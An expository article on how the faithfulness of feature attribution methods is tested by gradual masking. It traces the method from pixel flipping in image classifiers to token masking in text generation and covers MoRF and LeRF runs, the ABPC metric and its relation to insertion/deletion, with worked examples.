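# Testing the faithfulness of feature attribution in text generation by gradual token masking

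## Attribution scores, faithfulness and the image tests that came first

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, its attribution score, for how much that part contributed to the output. The parts are pixels in a photograph and small pieces of text in a prompt to a language model. Researchers need a way to check these methods because there are many and they often give different scores for the same input. One common check removes the input bit by bit, in the order of the scores, and records how the model's output changes. Researchers developed it for image classifiers around 2015 and soon applied it to text classifiers. Models that write free text came later, and the test is harder to use on them.

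### How a language model writes a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model continuing a five-token input should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one, and "Paris" a much lower one again.

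The network first computes a raw number for each token, the logit, which can take any positive or negative value. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\text{logit}(y_t))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\text{logit}(y'))}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the output, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of output tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary contained only three city names, with logits of 5, 3 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.

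Something still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one every time, which is efficient but, as *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, can yield repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Either way the chosen token joins the input, the model computes a new set of probabilities, and the process repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. This is autoregressive generation, and the text that comes out of the full prompt is the response. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For a response of three tokens that gives

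$$p(\text{response} \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

### Attribution scores and the methods that produce them

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model asked to translate "The dog is black." into French. The model responds "Le chien est noir." If only the prompt tokens can receive scores for "noir", the scores concentrate on "black", as one would hope. If the French words already written can also receive scores, most of the total goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. The model, the prompt and the attribution method are the same in both cases.

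The methods fall into a few main families. Gradient methods calculate how strongly a tiny change in each input value would change the output. The best known, Integrated Gradients, adds up these gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the real input. Relevance propagation starts from the output value and works back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. Attention methods use the weights with which a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, mixes information between tokens. Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output. The simplest of these is occlusion. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's occlusion score as the output with the feature present minus the output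 with it removed. LIME, a more elaborate perturbation method, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, and Shapley methods average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens.

Each family has known weaknesses. Perturbation needs many runs of the model, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Gradients in deep networks can be so noisy that they change much faster than the prediction they should explain. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), attention weights are at best a partial attribution, because they show where the model attends but not why that matters for the prediction.

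The methods agree less as more of the top-ranked words are compared. *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017) compared relevance propagation with a gradient method on a neural network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The two methods picked the same most relevant word in 81.9% of 1,165 posts, the same top two words in 42.6%, the same top three in 15.8%, and the same top four in 4.0%.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

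In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have one property without the other. Most people shown two different sets of highlighted words would choose the set that makes more sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this is the wrong test, because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

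An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions with the system than without it.

Human annotators can't supply an answer key. They can mark the words that ought to matter, but the model may have relied on others, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Annotators can't mark the words the model really used, because knowing those would already require the explanation being tested. Sun (2026) makes much the same point six years later in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writing that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly,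 so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. The exceptions are models simple enough to work out by hand, which large language models are not. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, and Nguyen used this to check that an implementation of Integrated Gradients was correct.

The remaining option is to intervene on the input. If a ranking of tokens is faithful, removing the top tokens should change the output a lot, and removing the bottom ones should change it little. Jacovi and Goldberg call such checks stress tests. They note that these tests assume that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and language gives plenty of reason to doubt it, since the meaning of "not good" depends on both words together. They also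 ask for a graded measure of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, because an explanation simplifies the model and will always differ from it on some input.

### From flipped pixels to image regions

The test began as a check on relevance propagation, a new method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to show that its scores corresponded to something in the classifier. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black. Then they flipped pixels by multiplying their values by −1, starting with those that had the highest attribution scores. The network's score for the correct digit dropped quickly. It dropped much more slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were near zero.

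The results on digits are also a good argument against judging attributions by human outlines of the object. Some of the highest-scoring pixels for a "3" were blank ones on its left side, where an "8" would have had strokes. Flipping the top-scoring pixels made the network classify threes as eights. An annotator asked to mark the digit would have marked the ink and missed those blank pixels.

Flipping works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to black or white, but the pixels in a photograph have no such obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box hides a flower but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), by largely the same group, therefore generalised the procedure from single pixels to regions, and from flipping to any operation that removes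 local information.

Their experiment used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, while ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet collection, consists mostly of objects. A classifier trained on MIT Places was used for both sets of scenes, and another trained on ImageNet was used for the ILSVRC2012 images. For every image, the researchers computed a heatmap, which gives each location an attribution score, and used it to rank non-overlapping regions of 9 by 9 pixels. They replaced the regions one at a time with random values, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. A hundred steps replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random values. They chose random values because they considered a region highly relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowered the score,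 so they did not want a replacement tailored to any particular image.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap with a random ordering of the regions. The heatmaps came from gradients (which they call sensitivity analysis), relevance propagation, and deconvolution, which maps the network's internal activity back onto the pixels. They measured the average drop in the classifier's score over all the steps and named this the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

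Relevance propagation produced the largest drop on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random order. The gradient heatmaps did worse, and on SUN397 they fell below random, so overwriting regions in random order damaged the prediction more than following the heatmap did. On MIT Places, gradient heatmaps from the same classifier beat random, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier having been trained on MIT Places images, with the SUN397 images lying outside that range. A gradient describes a function only in the immediate surroundings of an input, and where the function has not been trained, its output there may be almost arbitrary. The gap between the random order and the heatmaps was also smaller for the two scene datasets than for ImageNet, because a cluttered scene holds evidence nearly everywhere and it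 matters less which regions are overwritten first.

Relevance propagation, the winning method, came from the same laboratory as the test, so a reader may reasonably ask whether the test favours it. Samek and colleagues reply that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks regions by their relevance to the classification, which gives relevance propagation no built-in advantage. The reply seems fair, but the ranking of methods still depends on one way of destroying a region and on two classifiers.

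Samek and colleagues computed every heatmap for the label the classifier had predicted, then tracked that label's score as the image deteriorated. This design, which would matter a great deal later, required no human annotation or correct labels.

### Deleting words from a text classifier

In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied the test to text within about a year. Their classifier assigned newsgroup posts to one of twenty topics and got about 80% right. The network received each word as a vector of 300 numbers, and they "deleted" a word by setting its vector to zero, so the other words kept their positions. They used the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 tokens and computed attribution scores for each post's true topic.

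Arras and colleagues took posts that the network had classified correctly, deleted words from the highest score down, and plotted accuracy against the number of words removed. Accuracy fell fastest with relevance propagation, then with gradient scores, then with random deletion. For misclassified posts, they deleted from the lowest score up, hoping to remove the words that had caused the error. Relevance propagation raised accuracy, but gradient scores had less effect than random deletion. The gradients had been squared, so no score could be negative, and a low score meant only that a word had little influence. Relevance propagation gives negative scores to words that count against a topic. Whether scores can be negative therefore changes what the lowest ranks mean, which affects how well a method does in a test that starts from them.

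The 2017 follow-up, *What is relevant in a text document?*, deleted up to 50 words per post and added a run that used the network's wrong prediction as the target. Deleting the words that had supported the mistake raised accuracy, again most with relevance propagation. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended word deletion to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and again found a setting in which gradient scores did worse than chance.

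Word deletion became a standard measurement through ERASER, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call such a passage a rationale, and they use the same word for the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$ on input $x$, where $j$ is the class it predicted for the full input, and write $r$ for the rationale. The benchmark's two measures of faithfulness are

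$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the rationale removed and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model sees the rationale alone. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 without the rationale and stands at 0.85 with nothing else. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. A faithful rationale should score high on comprehensiveness and, somewhat confusingly given the name, low on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when the model grows more confident after losing the supposed evidence.

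Attribution scores do not come with a cut-off between rationale and the rest, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. They borrowed the name AOPC for this average, with credit to Samek and colleagues. On movie reviews, where the classifier itself was very accurate, they obtained these values:

| Source of the scores | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
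|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the human annotators but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME barely beat random scores on human agreement but did best on both measures of faithfulness. These results illustrate Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between explanations that convince people and explanations that are faithful to the model. The contrast was not as clear in every dataset. On the fact-checking data, LIME also led on human agreement, and where the classifier was poor, the real methods were often hard to tell apart from random scores.

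Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have done fairly well against other faithfulness measures. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) tested six measures by counting how often each rated the output of a real attribution method above random scores. With BERT, a widely used language model, as the classifier, comprehensiveness did so in 76.7% of cases on average and sufficiency in 73.6%, the two best results. A measure that counts how many tokens must be removed before the predicted class changes did so in 67.6%. The comparison relies on the assumption that real methods are more faithful than random scores, which is likely but is also part of what the measures are meant to establish. The measures can also contradict one another. For one film review, the best of four attribution methods by sufficiency was the worst by token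 count, and vice versa.

### What the classifier had supplied

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and area over the perturbation curve are still the usual measures for current language models. All of them use the term $m(x)_j$ or a close equivalent. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so the class it predicts from the full input still has a probability after half the input is removed. The experimenter can then subtract one probability from the other.

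*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each step of text generation as a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. When the answer is a single token, the older tests carry over almost unchanged, because that token is the class. A response of two hundred tokens is two hundred such classifications, and each one after the first also takes the tokens already generated as input. Nguyen lists one case for classifiers, where the quantity to explain is the probability of the class, and three for autoregressive models. These three differ in whether the target is one token or the whole span, and in whether the tokens already generated can receive attribution. When they could, in short answers to factual questions, they received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question.

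When part of the prompt is removed, the model may generate something different, such as a longer text, a refusal, or the same answer in other words. There is no fixed list of classes in which to look up the original response, and a paraphrase that any reader would accept as the same answer is a different sequence of tokens with a different probability.

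## Masking in two orders and measuring the area between the curves

Text generation has no class whose probability can be read after each masking step, so the experimenter has to choose another number to read from the model, called the output score, $f$. It could be the probability that the model still gives to its original response, or one of several alternatives. The masking procedure and the arithmetic are the same for every choice of $f$.

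### The procedure

The version for text follows the image test closely, with tokens in place of image regions and a second run in the opposite order.

1. Give the model the full prompt $x$, let it write its response, and keep that response as the thing to explain.
2. Compute an attribution score for each of the $L$ tokens in the prompt, and sort the tokens from the highest score to the lowest: $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$.
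3. Record the output score for the full prompt.
4. Mask $r_1$ and record the output score. Leave $r_1$ masked, mask $r_2$ as well, and record the score again. Continue until no token is left. This is the run with the most relevant tokens first, or MoRF.
5. Go back to the full prompt and do the same from the other end, starting with $r_L$. This is the run with the least relevant tokens first, or LeRF.
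6. At every step, subtract the MoRF score from the LeRF score. Average the differences.

The experimenter computes the attribution scores once, from the full prompt, and does not update them as tokens disappear. Masking is cumulative, so after step $k$ both runs have exactly $k$ tokens masked. In the notation of Samek and colleagues, with $g$ for the operation that masks one token, the runs are

$$x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(0)} = x, \qquad x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)} = g\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k-1)}, r_k\right)$$

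$$x_{\text{LeRF}}^{(0)} = x, \qquad x_{\text{LeRF}}^{(k)} = g\left(x_{\text{LeRF}}^{(k-1)}, r_{L+1-k}\right)$$

for $k$ from 1 to $L$. AOPC is again the average drop below the starting score. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the two runs:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(0)}\right) - f\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}\right) \right\rangle$$

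$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x_{\text{LeRF}}^{(k)}\right) - f\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}\right) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the inputs in the test. Samek and colleagues define AOPC only for the MoRF run, but the same formula works for the LeRF run. ABPC is the AOPC of the MoRF run minus that of the LeRF run.

Both areas are signed, so the gap counts as negative where the LeRF curve dips below the MoRF curve. A ranking that is good at the top and bad further down can therefore score near zero, which is why the curves are worth examining as well as the area. In an image experiment in the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest drop at the start of the MoRF run and then stagnated, a pattern that isn't visible in a single average.

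The two runs share their first and last inputs, so together they need $2L$ evaluations of the model. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that means 2,000 evaluations for each attribution method. The experimenter can save time by masking tokens in groups, so that $L$ becomes the number of groups, or by evaluating only a random sample of the steps, since the area is an average over steps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) bounds the error from sampling steps. If the output score lies between 0 and 1, the bound implies that 200 random steps give the area under one curve to within 0.1 at least 96% of the time, however long the input is.

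### What each order tests

A steep MoRF curve shows that the output depended on the top-ranked tokens, while a flat LeRF curve shows that the tokens left after masking the bottom-ranked ones were enough to preserve it. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends relevance propagation to transformers, applies this reasoning to language models and measures faithfulness by the area between the two curves.

The two orders correspond to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures of the ERASER benchmark. If the rationale consists of the top $k$ tokens, comprehensiveness is the drop at step $k$ of the MoRF run, and sufficiency is the drop at step $L-k$ of the LeRF run. ABPC is therefore average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency over all possible rationale sizes, provided that masking a token is equivalent to removing it.

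A MoRF run alone barely tests the lower part of the ranking. Masking the top few tokens often makes the output score collapse, and the order of the remaining tokens can then hardly change it. An attribution method that finds the one essential token and ranks the others at random can therefore do very well. Samek and colleagues accepted this limitation in their main experiment, where they cared only about the highly relevant regions.

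A steep MoRF curve may also partly reflect damage from masking that is unrelated to the information removed. A prompt full of gaps or placeholder symbols is unusual input for a language model, and the model may react to that. With only the MoRF curve, the experimenter can't tell whether the output collapsed because the top tokens mattered or because the model collapses whenever any three tokens are masked. The LeRF run serves as a control because it masks the same number of tokens at every step, in the same way, and differs only in which tokens it masks. The control is imperfect, since masking a noun may disturb the model more than masking a comma, but it removes the part of the damage that is common to all tokens.

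A flat LeRF curve may mean that the ranking is good, or that the masking is so gentle that the model can guess the masked tokens. The MoRF run distinguishes the two cases, because its curve also stays flat when the masking is too gentle.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers uses the five-word prompt "Name the capital of France", with each word treated as one token. The model responds "Paris" with a probability of 0.90. An attribution method ranks the tokens in the order "France", "capital", "Name", "of", "the". The output score is the probability of "Paris", and the discrepancy is one minus that probability, so a larger discrepancy means the model has moved further from its original response.

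| Tokens masked | Probability, MoRF | Probability, LeRF | LeRF minus MoRF | Discrepancy, MoRF | Discrepancy, LeRF | LeRF minus MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
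| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.258 | 0.630 | 0.372 | 0.742 | 0.370 | −0.372 |

Masking "France" alone lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, while masking "the" and "of" lowers it only to 0.85. The MoRF drops are 0, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, which add up to 3.85, so the AOPC is 3.85 / 6 = 0.642. The LeRF drops add up to 1.62, so the AOPC is 1.62 / 6 = 0.270. The ABPC is the difference between the two, 0.372.

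Some software instead uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines, and lets the horizontal axis run from 0 to 1. Each of the five strips is then 0.2 wide, so the area between the curves is 2.23 × 0.2 = 0.446. Both this area and the average are correct. When the curves meet at both ends, the trapezoidal area is $(L+1)/L$ times the average. This factor is 1.2 with five tokens and 1.002 with 500, so the choice matters only for short prompts or tests with few steps. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, point out that the two rules always give the same comparison between rankings. The rules treat only the endpoints differently, and the endpoints are the same for every ranking.

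The right half of the table shows the same experiment in terms of discrepancies, and every gap has the opposite sign. Here a good ranking makes the MoRF curve high and the LeRF curve low, so the correct formula is MoRF minus LeRF. Using the ABPC formula without swapping the terms gives −0.372, which may lead a reader to conclude that the attribution is worse than chance.

### From choosing a corruption to comparing attributions

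LeRF and ABPC first appeared in an appendix to the 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues, who used them to choose how to corrupt their images. They wanted an operation that removes information without adding misleading structure or making the image too unlike the classifier's training images. Such an operation should destroy the evidence for the class when applied to relevant regions and preserve it when applied to irrelevant ones, so the gap between the curves should be wide.

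They compared four operations on the SUN397 scenes. Uniform noise gave every pixel in a region a random colour. Dirichlet noise drew the colours instead from a distribution that imitates natural images, which tend to be brighter than uniform noise where there is sky. The constant option filled in the average colour at that position over all images. Blur smoothed the region and was the only operation to keep some local information.

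Blur worked poorly as a mask because the classifier could still recognise a scene whose most relevant regions were out of focus, so the MoRF curve stayed fairly flat. Constant values did not cause an abrupt drop either. Both kinds of noise produced a much larger ABPC. They also made the LeRF curve fall faster than blur did, but this effect was far smaller than their effect on the MoRF curve.

ABPC depends on the ranking, the masking operation and the output score. A comparison of attribution methods keeps the masking fixed and varies the ranking, but Samek and colleagues did the reverse. Their ranking always came from relevance propagation, so the result favours masking with noise for that kind of heatmap, and a different kind might have favoured a different operation.

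Other researchers did not take up the measure for years. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, arrived at the same formula from a different problem, named it the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), and mentioned the old appendix in a footnote.

Their problem was that MoRF and LeRF often rank different attribution methods first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) had already described how methods that score well in one order can score poorly in the other. Blücher and colleagues give an example with three methods. When they replaced the original pixels with pixels from random training images, Integrated Gradients came first under MoRF and last under LeRF. The two ranks swapped when they filled in the missing parts with a diffusion model,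 which generates realistic images.

Blücher and colleagues explain this through the curve for a random ranking. If the masking is so harsh that masking tokens at random drives the output score close to zero, even a perfect ranking can't make the MoRF curve fall much faster, so all methods get similar MoRF results. But the LeRF curve can stay well above the random curve, so it separates good methods from bad ones. With gentle masking, the LeRF results are similar and the MoRF curve separates the methods. If the output score is a probability and the area under the random curve is $R$, a ranking can improve on random by at most about $R$ in the MoRF run and $1-R$ in the LeRF run. These limits add up to 1 regardless of the masking.

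They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of replacing pixels, four region sizes and two classifiers. As predicted, the spread between attribution methods rose with $R$ under MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with $R$ under LeRF (−0.92). Across the set-ups, MoRF alone produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods and LeRF alone produced 23. The combined measure produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Each method's score also varied less across set-ups under the combined measure. For relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0110 under MoRF, 0.0128 under LeRF and 0.0005 under the combined measure.

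This is good evidence for using both orders, but it seems too strong to say, as Blücher and colleagues do, that combining them removes the dependence on how one masks. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) tried the measure with more attribution methods and more kinds of replacement, and found that the rankings still changed to some extent.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Picard and colleagues show that even for a linear model, the best attribution method depends on how inputs are masked. If the replacement is zero, masking an input changes the output by the input's weight times its value, and methods such as Integrated Gradients are optimal. If masking adds random noise to the input, the average change depends on the weight alone, and plain gradients are optimal. The optimal methods are the same whether the test removes the most relevant inputs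 first or builds the input up from nothing, so combining the two tests cannot cancel the preference they share. Using both orders removes the effect of how much damage masking does overall, which explains much of the disagreement but not all of it.

### Reversed, random and rescaled rankings

Reversing a ranking negates its ABPC. If "the" moves to the top and "France" to the bottom, the new MoRF run masks the same tokens in the same order as the old LeRF run, and vice versa. Every gap keeps its size but changes its sign, so the example would score −0.372. A clearly negative value therefore means that the tokens at the bottom of the ranking mattered more than those at the top. *AttnLRP* tested attribution methods on next-word prediction in Wikipedia text, using Meta's language model LLaMA 2-7b. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored −3.49, while a random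 ranking scored −0.07 with an uncertainty of 0.13.

The expected ABPC of a random ranking is zero. After $k$ steps of either the MoRF or the LeRF run, the masked tokens are a random set of size $k$, so the two output scores have the same expected value and the expected gap is zero at every step. Hama and colleagues prove this for the whole area and show that it holds however strongly the inputs interact. On a single prompt, a random ranking can still score well or badly by luck. With five tokens there are 120 possible orders, so a random draw has a 1 in 60 chance of producing either the ranking in the example or its exact reverse.

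A single curve has no such natural zero. The AOPC of a random ranking is usually well above zero, because masking anything tends to lower the output, and it changes with the model and the masking. Hama and colleagues considered measuring one curve against a straight line between its endpoints, but this works only if the inputs do not interact. For example, a prompt might have two tokens, either of which is enough to produce the response. The output score is 0.90 with one or both tokens and 0.05 with neither. Both possible rankings give a curve well above the straight line, although neither is better than the other. The MoRF and LeRF curves coincide, so ABPC is zero, as it should be.

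The procedure uses attribution scores only to sort the tokens, so only their order affects the curves. Scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 give exactly the same curves as scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. An attribution method can overstate the share of its top token tenfold without changing its ABPC, so a high ABPC is no reason to trust statements such as "this word accounts for 60% of the output". Multiplying all scores by a positive number, or taking their logarithm if they are all positive, also leaves the curves unchanged. Taking absolute values or squares can change the ranking when some scores are negative, for example by moving a token with a score of −3 from the bottom to near the top.

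It may seem that the best order must be the one that sorts tokens by how much they contribute, but contributions can overlap. Hama and colleagues construct an example with three inputs. Say that token A adds 3 to the output score, B adds 2 and C adds 1, but that A and B partly repeat each other, so that together they add 3.5 rather than 5. Shapley values divide the overlap equally and give A 2.25, B 1.25 and C 1. The natural ranking is therefore A, B, C. Yet the LeRF run does better with A, C, B:

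| Ranking | LeRF scores | LeRF average | MoRF scores | MoRF average | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4.5, 3.5, 3, 0 | 2.750 | 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.125 | 0.625 |
| A, C, B | 4.5, 4, 3, 0 | 2.875 | 4.5, 3, 2, 0 | 2.375 | 0.500 |

While A is present, B is partly redundant and C is worth more, so ranking C second scores better in a LeRF run. A MoRF run masks A first, after which B is no longer redundant and masking it next does the most damage. Hama and colleagues use this example to show that the Shapley ranking may not score best under one order alone. In this example, it does score best when both orders are combined.

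This holds whenever tokens interact only in pairs. In the LeRF run the token ranked $i$ is present in $L+1-i$ of the recorded inputs, and in the MoRF run it is present in $i$ of them, so its own contribution enters the sum of the gaps with weight $L+1-2i$. An interaction between the tokens ranked $i$ and $j$ counts only while both are present, and its weight works out at $L+1-i-j$, which is exactly halfway between the weights of the two tokens. The sum thus treats the interaction as if each token owned half of it, as Shapley values do. If $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of the token ranked $i$, then

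$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} (L+1-2i)\,\phi_i$$

for a single prompt, and sorting by Shapley value gives the largest possible result. The formula does not hold in general once three or more tokens interact, which surely happens in language. Still, it gives some idea of what the test rewards. A token's place should reflect its average usefulness, both when most of the prompt is present and when most of it is gone.

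### Insertion and deletion

Many papers report insertion and deletion instead of MoRF and LeRF. Both measures come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced an attribution method for image classifiers. Deletion, which is a MoRF run, removes pixels from the image, most important first, and takes the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a higher area is better.

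Insertion uses the same inputs as LeRF in reverse order. After the experimenter restores the top $j$ tokens, the bottom $L-j$ tokens are still masked, which is the input at step $L-j$ of the LeRF run. In the Paris example, the insertion scores are 0.05, 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the LeRF column read from bottom to top. Reversing the scores does not change their average, so the insertion area is 0.630. Subtracting the deletion area of 0.258 gives 0.372, which equals the ABPC.

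The equality requires both runs to use the same replacement, but the original measures used different ones. Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels to a blurred image but deleted them by setting them to a constant value. A classifier can mistake an oval patch of real pixels on a plain background for a balloon, and blurring the background makes this less likely. Blur is a poor choice for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Møller and colleagues still follow this convention. Subtracting one published area from the other therefore mixes two kinds of masking, so the result is not an ABPC, and a random ranking need not average zero on it.

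The equality also requires the full range, from no tokens masked to all of them. Suppose each run stops after two steps. The LeRF run gives 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and the MoRF run gives 0.90, 0.30 and 0.15, so the average gap is 0.427. The insertion run gives 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70, which average 0.383. The deletion average is 0.450, so insertion minus deletion is −0.067. The two measures have opposite signs, even though the model, prompt and ranking are the same.

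This is because the two shortened runs visit different inputs. LeRF begins at the full prompt and stops after removing only two unimportant words. Insertion begins at the fully masked prompt and stops after restoring only "France" and "capital". For images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion because it starts close to the original, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. The paper also finds that insertion favours attribution maps that spread over a larger area, while deletion favours sharp ones.

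Stopping early does not affect the behaviour of reversed and random rankings, since the arguments about them apply to each step separately. But it changes the area between the curves, here from 0.372 to 0.427, because it leaves out the later steps, where the curves come together again. Samek and colleagues stopped early in their main experiment, so their areas are not comparable with those from a complete run. Partly for this reason, Hama and colleagues prefer to replace every input, and their results about the area assume that this is done.

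### Signs, ranges and names

Terminology varies, and the same word can refer to different quantities. For example, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) calls the two orders positive and negative perturbation. The positive order removes the most relevant tokens first, so a smaller area under its curve is better.

| Work | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Area between the curves |
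|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | MoRF | LeRF | ABPC |
| Blücher and colleagues | MIF (most influential first) | LIF (least influential first) | SRG |
| *Generic Attention-model Explainability* | Positive perturbation | Negative perturbation | Areas reported separately |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Deletion | Insertion, run backwards | Areas reported separately |

The divisor varies too. Samek and colleagues divide the sum of the gaps by $L+1$, which gives 0.372 in the Paris example. Blücher and colleagues divide the same sum by $L$, which gives 0.446, and Hama and colleagues do not divide it, which gives 2.23. If the output score is a probability, Samek and colleagues' measure cannot exceed $(L-1)/(L+1)$, because the curves meet at both ends. This limit is 0.67 for five tokens and close to 1 for a long prompt. The area has no upper limit when the output score is unbounded.

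Blücher and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether higher or lower scores are better. Its equation for the two one-sided measures labels MIF "higher better" and LIF "lower better". The diagram of the curves shows the opposite, and so does the definition of SRG as LIF minus MIF, where a high value is better. The diagram and the definition agree with the rest of the paper, so the labels in the equation were probably swapped by mistake.

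Hama and colleagues use "area between the curves" (ABC) to mean the area between a single run's curve and the straight line joining its endpoints. Adding their ABC for insertion to their ABC for deletion gives the unscaled ABPC.

The word "deletion" needs the most care because it is used for two opposite masking orders. Møller and colleagues define a deletion curve that keeps the top-ranked features, removes the bottom-ranked ones, and records one minus the similarity to the original output, which makes it a LeRF run measured as a discrepancy. In the Paris example its average is 0.370, while deletion as Petsiuk and colleagues define it averages 0.258. Lower is better for both, so a table of results would not show that they remove tokens in opposite orders. With Møller and colleagues' version and a single kind of masking, the deletion area is one minus the insertion area, so reporting both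 adds no information about what happens when the most relevant tokens are removed first.

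## Choosing what to measure when there is no target class

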